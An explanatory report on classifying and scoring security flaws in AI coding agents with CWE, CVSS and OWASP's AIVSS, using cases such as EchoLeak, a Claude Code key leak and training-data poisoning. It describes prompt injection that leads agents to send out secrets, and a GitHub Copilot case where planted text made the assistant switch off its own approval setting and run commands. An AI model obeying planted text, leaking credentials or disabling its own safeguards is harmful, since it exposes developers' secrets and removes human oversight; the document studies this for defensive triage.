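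GitGuardian has no count of secrets in prompts, but 28% of incidents at its business customers occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people often share keys during urgent repairs. Developers in a hurry probably share keys with coding assistants too.

The tool may then save what it received. Many agents keep a session file so that the developer can resume a conversation, and a password that the agent read may still be there months later. MITRE allows CWE-532 (Insertion of Sensitive Information into Log File) to be used for real vulnerabilities, and it fits a debugging log exactly. CWE-312 (Cleartext Storage of Sensitive Information) may be better for a session file that the product needs to work, because the fix is to protect the file or remove the secret from it.

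Each extra copy of a secret gives a thief another place to find it. GitGuardian examined data that malicious npm packages had collected from 6,943 machines in an attack called Shai-Hulud 2. It found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked, and each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Most of the machines were automated build servers, not developers' own computers. The malware did not search AI agents' memory folders, so the data can't show how many copies agents add.

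This is a problem for the data-path view because an investigator needs a record of what the agent read. A tool could log the name of the settings file and replace the password with a placeholder, which would record the route without storing the secret.

### When an attacker gets a tool to send a secret out

Prompt injection can lead an agent to put a key in a public reply or send it to a stranger's server. In that case, CWE-1427 is the first weakness in the chain. The main label could be CWE-201 if the tool should have checked what it was sending, or CWE-250 if the agent had no need to read the key. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN group showing that a repository that looks clean can put a Claude Code user's credentials at risk.

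A tool can also send out a key without the model doing anything. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, before version 2.0.65 of Claude Code, a malicious repository could include a settings file that redirected the tool's requests to an attacker's server. When a developer opened the project, Claude Code read the file and sent requests to that server before asking whether the developer trusted the project. Those requests could contain the developer's Anthropic API key, which lets the holder use the account.

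HackerNoon's *Claude Code Security Analysis* (2026) credits the discovery to Aviv Donenfeld and Oded Vanunu of Check Point Research, who published their account on February 25, 2026. The CVE record, MITRE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026), had appeared five weeks earlier, and by then users with automatic updates already had the fix. CISA listed no known exploitation in the record. A developer who had opened a suspicious project with an older version would still need to cancel the key, because updating the program can't recover a leaked key.

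GitHub, the CNA for this record, chose CWE-522 (Insufficiently Protected Credentials), which is better than CWE-200 because it specifies what leaked. But a developer who saw only the label might try to store the key more safely, and that would not have helped because Claude Code attached the key to the request. The flaw was that Claude Code applied a stranger's setting before the user had approved the project. CWE-15 (External Control of System or Configuration Setting) describes that flaw, so a chain from CWE-15 to CWE-522 would be more informative. This is not an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability because the attack didn't depend on anything a model generated.

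*AI Coding Assistants' Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) describes a more mixed group of flaws, reported in autumn 2026, in the browsers inside Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. A malicious page could steal credentials, access files on the developer's computer, or cause an agent to turn off its own safeguards.

Only the last of these necessarily involves a model. If the browser lets a page open local files directly, CWE-552 (Files or Directories Accessible to External Parties) would fit, and the vendor should isolate the browser from the rest of the computer. If instructions on the page cause the agent to open the files, the vendor also has to limit what the agent may do after reading untrusted text. Classifying the whole group as "information disclosure" would not distinguish these cases.

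### Whether one category helps

A single category is useful to somebody whose secret has leaked because, whatever the cause, they have to cancel the secret, replace it and check whether anyone used it. Many secrets from 2022 still work, which suggests that organisations often neglect to cancel them, so a label that prompts them to do so has some value.

The category is much less useful for preventing the next leak. The advisories that Shifat and colleagues matched to sensitive information disclosure had no dominant CWE entry. GitGuardian describes a path traversal flaw at Smithery.ai, which hosts MCP servers. The flaw exposed a token that gave access to the keys of thousands of customers. Although this was a disclosure, CWE-22 (path traversal) is the right label because Smithery had to fix how it checked file paths.

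MITRE groups CWE-200 and CWE-201 under sensitive information exposure, but it puts CWE-798, which covers hard-coded credentials, under access control. A company that used the exposure grouping to count leaked secrets would miss the keys in its source code.

| Cause | Closest label | Repair, besides replacing the secret | CVE record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes a key into code | CWE-798, or CWE-259 for a password | Load the key from a secrets manager | Possible for a published product, not for private code |
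| Model repeats a memorised key | None settled; perhaps CWE-212 | Remove keys from training data and filter output | Unlikely |
| Developer pastes a secret into a prompt | None if the tool worked as described | Warn the developer before sending | None |
| Log or session file stores it | CWE-532 or CWE-312 | Leave the secret out, or protect the file | Possible if the product does this by default |
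| Attacker gets an agent to send it | CWE-201 or CWE-250, often after CWE-1427 | Limit what the agent can read and where it can send data | Possible if the vendor accepts the report |

Memorised keys are unlikely to get a CVE record because a vendor may treat them as model behaviour, which OpenAI, for example, excludes from its CVE policy. Pasted secrets don't qualify because the product has no flaw. Most keys in public code don't get a record either. GitGuardian found nearly 600 leaked secrets for every CVE record of any kind that CVE.ICU counted in 2025.

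CVE records therefore over-represent leaks caused by a flaw in a vendor's product. Anyone who used them to plan prevention would give too little attention to developers' habits and private code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Companies that pay for such monitoring may not be typical, but anyone who steals a copy of an internal repository can get every working key in it.

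## Whether CVSS can score these threats

The CWE labels for secret leakage help a developer decide what to repair, but not which flaws to repair first. A severity score would help with that. Suppose the tennis club's agent reads a hostile bug report and posts some of the club's private code in a public reply. CVSS can score this leak, but two careful scorers could rate it more than two points apart.

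### One leak and four scores

A CVSS 3.1 base score combines exploitability (how easily an attacker can use the flaw) with impact (how much damage follows). The scorer chooses a value for each metric, and each value has a fixed weight. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, reproduce the weights:

| Metric | Weights |
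|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.22 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85, low 0.62 (0.68 if scope changes), high 0.27 (0.50 if scope changes) |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) impact | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

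The formula, from NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, depends on the scope (S):

```
exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
base impact = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Scope unchanged:
  impact = 6.42 × base impact
  score  = impact + exploitability

Scope changed:
  impact = 7.52 × (base impact − 0.029) − 3.25 × (base impact − 0.02)^15
  score  = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability)
```

Scores cannot exceed 10 and always round up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero, so is the score.

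Most CVSS values are easy to choose for the club's leak. The attack works over a network, has low complexity and needs no special access. The attacker can read a lot of data but can't alter it or disrupt service. In CVSS shorthand, that is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/C:H/I:N/A:N.

The other two metrics, user interaction and scope, are harder to score. User interaction is "required" if a maintainer has to ask the agent to look at new reports, but "none" if the agent starts whenever a report arrives. Scope is "unchanged" if the agent and the private code fall under the same security authority, and a scorer could argue that they do because the agent works with the developer's permissions. Scope is "changed" if the scorer treats the code-hosting service, which has its own access controls, as a separate component.

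With no user interaction and unchanged scope, the calculation is:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

score ≈ 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5

| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction required | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| No user interaction | 7.5 | 8.6 |

Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, so either judgement alone moves the leak from medium to high. If a company promises to fix high-severity flaws within a week, for example, that deadline might or might not apply to the leak, depending on how the scorer interprets "scope".

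### What version 4.0 changes

CVSS 4.0 has no scope metric, but the scorer still has to decide whether the private code belongs to the agent's system or the hosting service's. The separate impact ratings for the two systems reflect that decision.

User interaction now has three values, which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists as none, passive and active. "Passive" suits a maintainer who asks the agent to sort the new reports without knowing that one is hostile. "Active" would suit an attack that works only if the maintainer approves a particular command.

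The new metric for attack requirements is also useful. Amazon noted in its record for Kiro Web that an attack might work only with certain models, and a scorer could treat that as a condition in the target under this metric.

FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, owns CVSS. According to its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), if the scorer leaves out details about current threats or the customer's environment, the base score assumes the highest severity for them. A vendor can use supplemental metrics to describe a vulnerability further, such as by recording that an attack is easy to automate, but these metrics do not change the score.

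Version 4.0 also replaces the single formula above with groups of similar flaws, which experts ranked by severity. A flaw's score depends mainly on its group, so a team that sorts its flaws by score should use only one version.

### Attacks that succeed only sometimes

When Nakibly and Babo replayed real prompt injection attacks, even the most vulnerable model followed them only some of the time. CVSS 3.1 has no metric for how often an attack succeeds. The closest is attack complexity, which can only be "low" or "high". Choosing "high" would cut the club's score from 7.5 to 5.9, whether the attack worked 5% of the time or 60%.

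"High" could also be misleading for an attack that rarely works, because attackers can try again. If each hostile report had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who posted 50 of them would probably succeed:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Real attempts may not be independent, since a model that ignores a piece of text once may ignore it every time. The maintainers might also notice the first few reports. CVSS 4.0 is somewhat better here because its attack requirements metric covers attacks that may need several attempts, but that metric also has only two values.

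Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest adding success rates to future scoring systems, though they acknowledge that the rates are hard to measure. A rate also applies only to one model, one version of the tool and one set of attacks. A vendor that switched models would have to measure it again, but a base score is supposed to stay constant over time.

### Harm that depends on permissions

OWASP ranks excessive agency higher in its 2026 list than before. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is ...*, treats this change as a sign of how much now depends on an agent's permissions. Permissions also have a large effect on CVSS scores. The table assumes the same hostile report, no user interaction and unchanged scope.

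| What the club's agent can do | Impact ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Read only code that is already public | C:N/I:N/A:N | 0 |
| Read private code as well | C:H/I:N/A:N | 7.5 |
| Read, change and delete private code | C:H/I:H/A:H | 9.8 |

The vendor has to publish one score for all its customers. According to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, the base score assumes "the reasonable worst case impact" across the environments where people use the product. Scorers should leave out unreasonable configurations. The version 3.1 *User Guide* describes these as configurations that deliberately make the target vulnerable, for example by disabling security features, or that conflict with the vendor's documented guidance.

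That rule works well when a customer has turned off a firewall. It is harder to apply to an agent, because customers may give it wide permissions so that it can do its job. If a vendor advertises an agent that can repair and release a website without supervision, the reasonable worst case includes permission to change the site.

CVSS lets customers correct for this through its environmental metrics. The club could replace the vendor's ratings with its own and arrive at a score of 0 for an agent that reads only public code. But customers who rely on the published score never make this adjustment for permissions.

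The same user guide allows several base scores for one vulnerability if it affects several versions or platforms. Vendors could extend this practice to agents and publish a score for each standard set of permissions, such as "read only" and "can run commands". Customers would then only have to pick the score that matches the permissions they gave the agent.

### Poisoning without a fixed target

A CVSS score requires a vulnerable system, and when training data is poisoned, several systems could qualify. For example, an attacker publishes unsafe code examples before anyone knows that a tennis club will have a website. A company trains a model on the examples, the model writes an unsafe query for the club's site, and a stranger later uses that query to steal from the club.

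The website's flaw is easy to score because it is ordinary SQL injection, but the model is much harder to score. Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored CodeBreaker, the attack that disguises insecure training examples, at 8.5. They rated it as having low attack complexity, low privileges required, no user interaction, changed scope, high integrity impact and low confidentiality impact.

Several of those choices could reasonably be different. Anyone can publish code, so an attacker arguably needs no privileges, which would raise the score to 9.3. But the attacker cannot control whether the examples survive filtering, and a developer has to accept the resulting code. Setting attack complexity to high and user interaction to required, again with no privileges, would give 6.9.

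CVSS 4.0 fits poisoning a little better, because the model can be the vulnerable system and the programs it writes can be the subsequent systems. The scorer still has to guess what those programs will do, since the same poisoned model could be used to write only games or to write hospital software.

### How Microsoft and the NVD scored EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could email someone hidden instructions. Copilot might later read them while answering the recipient's question and disclose internal data. The flaw closely resembles the club's leak, and two organisations scored it.

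Microsoft scored CVE-2025-32711 at 9.3, which is critical (Genevois Informatique, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025), and the NVD scored it at 7.5, which is high (Aqua Security, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025).

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector, complexity, privileges, user interaction | Network, low, none, none | Network, low, none, none |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality impact | High | High |
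| Integrity impact | Low | None |
| Availability impact | None | None |
| Score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

The NVD and the vendor agreed on everything about how the attack works. Changing only the scope would raise the NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and adding a low integrity impact would account for the rest of the difference. Vendors rarely rate their own flaws higher than outside analysts do, so self-interest is a poor explanation for this gap.

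Both also chose "none" for user interaction, although the recipient had to use Copilot. That is defensible, because the person did nothing unusual, but a stricter reading would count using Copilot as interaction and lower the scores to 8.2 and 6.5. Second scores like this will become rarer now that the NVD no longer routinely scores flaws that a vendor has already scored.

A later flaw in the same product suggests that scoring practice is not settled. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) lists CVE-2025-53787, another disclosure flaw, at 7.5 with unchanged scope. The page also gives integrity as "none" in the CVSS shorthand but "low" in the list of metrics. A low rating would make the score 8.2.

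The attack vector for CVE-2025-53773, a vulnerability in GitHub Copilot, is debatable. Planted text could lead the coding assistant to change its own settings so that it no longer asked for approval, and then to run commands on the developer's computer. The impact ratings are high for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the developer has to be using the assistant. The score is 7.8 if the attack is considered local, because the commands run on the developer's machine, or 8.8 if it is considered a network attack, because a stranger's text started it. Both scores are in the high band, so the choice would affect only the order of repairs within that band.

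### A 2024 test with 56 attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan made one of the first systematic attempts to score attacks on language models. They chose eight published attacks of each of seven types, including prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoning and the extraction of training data. They scored all 56 with CVSS 3.1 and three other systems:

- **DREAD**, a method from Microsoft, averages five ratings such as damage and reproducibility.
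- **OWASP Risk Rating** multiplies likelihood by impact and includes business harm, such as damage to a company's reputation.
- **SSVC** (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) uses a decision tree instead of a number and ends in advice such as "scheduled" or "immediate".

Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) supplied the ratings, which the researchers averaged and checked. They had first tried the method on nine older CVE records, and the models' CVSS ratings fully matched the NVD's for seven of them. Those published scores may have been in the models' training data, so the result is weaker evidence for the method than it appears.

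The researchers concluded that the existing systems are inadequate, because the ratings varied too little to tell attacks apart. For example, the attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks.

But a metric can be correct even if its value rarely varies. If nearly all attacks on language models arrive over a network, then nearly all of them should be scored "network". The researchers also looked for variation within each type of attack, where impacts are likely to be similar.

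Their CVSS scores contain errors as well. Recomputing all 56 from the published ratings gives a different result in four cases:

| Attack | Printed score | Recomputed score |
|---|---|---|
| SCAV (jailbreak) | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Simple Adaptive Attack (jailbreak) | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| PAL (jailbreak) | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| GCQ (jailbreak) | 5.4 | 3.7 |

The paper's formula for unchanged scope also multiplies the result by 1.08, which NIST's equations do only when the scope changes. The researchers do not seem to have used the formula they printed, since their other scores match NIST's.

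The corrected CVSS scores range from 3.7 to 9.3, with 13 different values covering every severity band from low to critical. The eight prompt injection attacks alone range from 5.9 to 9.3, which is hard to call minimal variation. SSVC separated those eight attacks less well, with seven rated as needing immediate action.

The study is more useful as evidence about how language models score threats. Llama marked user interaction as "required" because the attacker had to type something, until the researchers explained that the metric concerns people other than the attacker. Perplexity rated the confidentiality impact of the same jailbreaks differently in separate conversations. The researchers corrected some ratings by asking the models pointed questions, so the final scores partly reflect the researchers' opinions. Models have improved a lot since then, but it is still worth checking whether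 a model gives the same threat the same CVSS score each time.

### One score for a whole weakness type

Some scanners and researchers avoid these judgements by giving every flaw of one CWE type the same score. Morkonda and colleagues did this in their test of seven coding tools, following GitHub's approach. For each CWE type, they used the 75th percentile of the CVSS scores of CVE records with that label. SQL injection got 8.8, hard-coded credentials 9.8 and cross-site scripting 6.1.

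Scoring flaws by type is a sensible way to sort thousands of scanner alerts that nobody has time to read, but a poor way to describe a particular flaw. Suppose only logged-in members can use the tennis club's unsafe surname search. The flaw scores 4.3 if the database account can read only a few court times, and 6.5 if it can read every member's private details. It scores 8.8 if the account can also alter and delete everything, which is the only case where the type score is right.

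The method also produces mostly high ratings because it scores each flaw by its weakness type, and 11 of the 12 types in the study have a high or critical score. Any flaw of those 11 types gets a high or critical rating regardless of the code it appears in. The paper's conclusion that most of the flaws were critical or high is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the generated code was. For example, many of the findings were sample code with debug mode left on, which scored 7.0 because the researchers filed it under CWE-200.

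CVE records are also an uneven sample. People are more likely to report serious flaws in published products than minor ones in small private websites, where generated code often ends up. For a newer type such as CWE-1427 (prompt injection), there may be too few records to calculate a stable percentile.

### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP has proposed the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) as a supplement to CVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to March 19, 2026. Its premise is that the same flaw does more harm in an agent that can plan, remember and act. For example, OWASP compares SQL injection in a passive reporting tool with SQL injection in an agent that could also interpret the stolen data and email it to a competitor.

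The assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score and rates ten factors as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full):

- autonomy, or acting without human approval
- the breadth and power of its tools
- how far natural language controls its actions
- use of information from its surroundings
- variation in its behaviour for the same input
- opacity, or how hard its decisions are to trace
- memory that lasts between sessions
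- the ability to change identity or role
- interaction with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

The formula adds part of the gap between the base score and 10:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an attack and 0.50 if no attack is known. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

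In one of OWASP's ten examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant so that it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the factors add up to 6.5:

uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 ≈ 7.1

So a low-severity flaw becomes a high-severity one. When a score rises this much, OWASP advises teams to limit the agent, for instance by reducing its autonomy or memory, instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw. That is good advice, and a team would not have got it from a CVSS base score.

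The scores are less convincing. OWASP gave this assistant the full point for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goal, but OWASP's scoring guide reserves the full point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate or run code. A half point would lower the result to 6.7, which is medium. OWASP also set user interaction to "active" because the attacker has to hold a conversation, the same misreading that Mansour Bahar and Wazan had to correct in Llama. Correcting it here would raise the base score and reduce the uplift.

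Some of the ten factors could be measured. A tester could run the same request 100 times to see how much an agent's behaviour varies, or list every action it can take without approval. But OWASP's guide does not set a number of runs or a threshold. It only distinguishes "bounded variance with strict guardrails" from "high variance" with weak guardrails, so the rating is a judgement.

It is also unclear whether the factors describe the agent or the attack. In an example about a sabotaged software library, OWASP rates the natural language factor 0 because the attack doesn't use natural language, even if the agent takes instructions in English. In an example about a faked identity, several ratings describe the attacker's own deepfake agent.

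These judgements matter because the factors can outweigh the flaw's CVSS score. Before any reduction for mitigation, the formula is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. In the example of the shifted goal, the CVSS score has a weight of 37%, so even a flaw with a base score near zero would get 6.3. For the agent with the highest factors in OWASP's examples, the minimum would be 9.2, so every flaw with those factor ratings would be rated critical.

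As a result, AIVSS separates the examples less than CVSS does. The ten score from 2.1 to 9.4 on CVSS and from 7.1 to 10.0 on AIVSS, where seven of them are critical.

The mitigation factor can also make scores too low. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, but strong protection reduces the whole total by a third, which can push the result below that floor. OWASP's example of tool misuse, which has a CVSS score of 9.4, would fall to 6.6. A control such as human approval may also count twice, first by lowering the autonomy rating and then as a mitigation.

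OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report how well their protections work. It also warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because they are ordinal: they give a ranking, but equal gaps between scores may not mean equal differences in severity. The same objection applies to the AIVSS formula, which adds up ten ordinal ratings. *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*, an early proposal, used a quite different method that gave AI-specific metrics a fixed weight of 45%.

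The weights in CVSS, like those in AIVSS, came from expert opinion. But *Understanding CVSS v3.1* explains that experts first sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups and then adjusted the formula until its scores matched those groups. OWASP could do the same for AIVSS with real flaws in agents.

### Severity, risk and a fair test

Defenders of CVSS can answer much of the criticism by pointing out that it measures severity, not risk, which also depends on the likelihood of an attack. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification for version 4.0, excludes some consequences, such as reputational damage, from the system. On this view, an attack's low success rate should not change the severity score, and customers should account for the agent's permissions in their own adjustments.

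A separate tool, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists an estimate of about 7% for EchoLeak on November 16, 2026, compared with STAR Labs' figure of 0.7% for the Business Chat flaw in August. EchoLeak's estimate is hard to interpret because Microsoft had already issued an official fix, but unlike the CVSS score of 9.3, it estimates likelihood.

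The defence is sound, but it does not explain the gap between Microsoft's and the NVD's scores, because both were scoring severity. It also does not settle how to score poisoning, where scorers can disagree about which system is vulnerable. Ma and colleagues' finding that about half of LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities were critical depends on such judgements.

Scorers also disagree about conventional flaws, but researchers could use Ma and colleagues' records to test whether scorers disagree more about flaws involving AI. Several trained scorers could independently rate the 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and the 75 conventional flaws in similar software, using both versions of CVSS. AI would not be a special problem for CVSS if they agreed about equally often on the two groups. If they agreed less often on the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, comparing their ratings on each metric would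 show whether scope, user interaction or another metric caused the disagreement, and FIRST could write guidance on that metric.

A second experiment could test how well the scores match the damage attacks cause. Researchers would install each product with several fixed sets of permissions, run each attack 100 times on several models, and record how often it worked and what the attacker could read, change or delete. They would then compare the results with rankings by CVSS base score, CVSS score adjusted for the permissions, and AIVSS score. If AIVSS matched the observed damage best, scoring its ten factors would be worth the effort. If the adjusted CVSS score did just as well, a vendor could skip the factors and publish a list of permissions. The hardest part may be deciding how to compare a stolen password with a deleted database, which the researchers would have to agree on beforehand.
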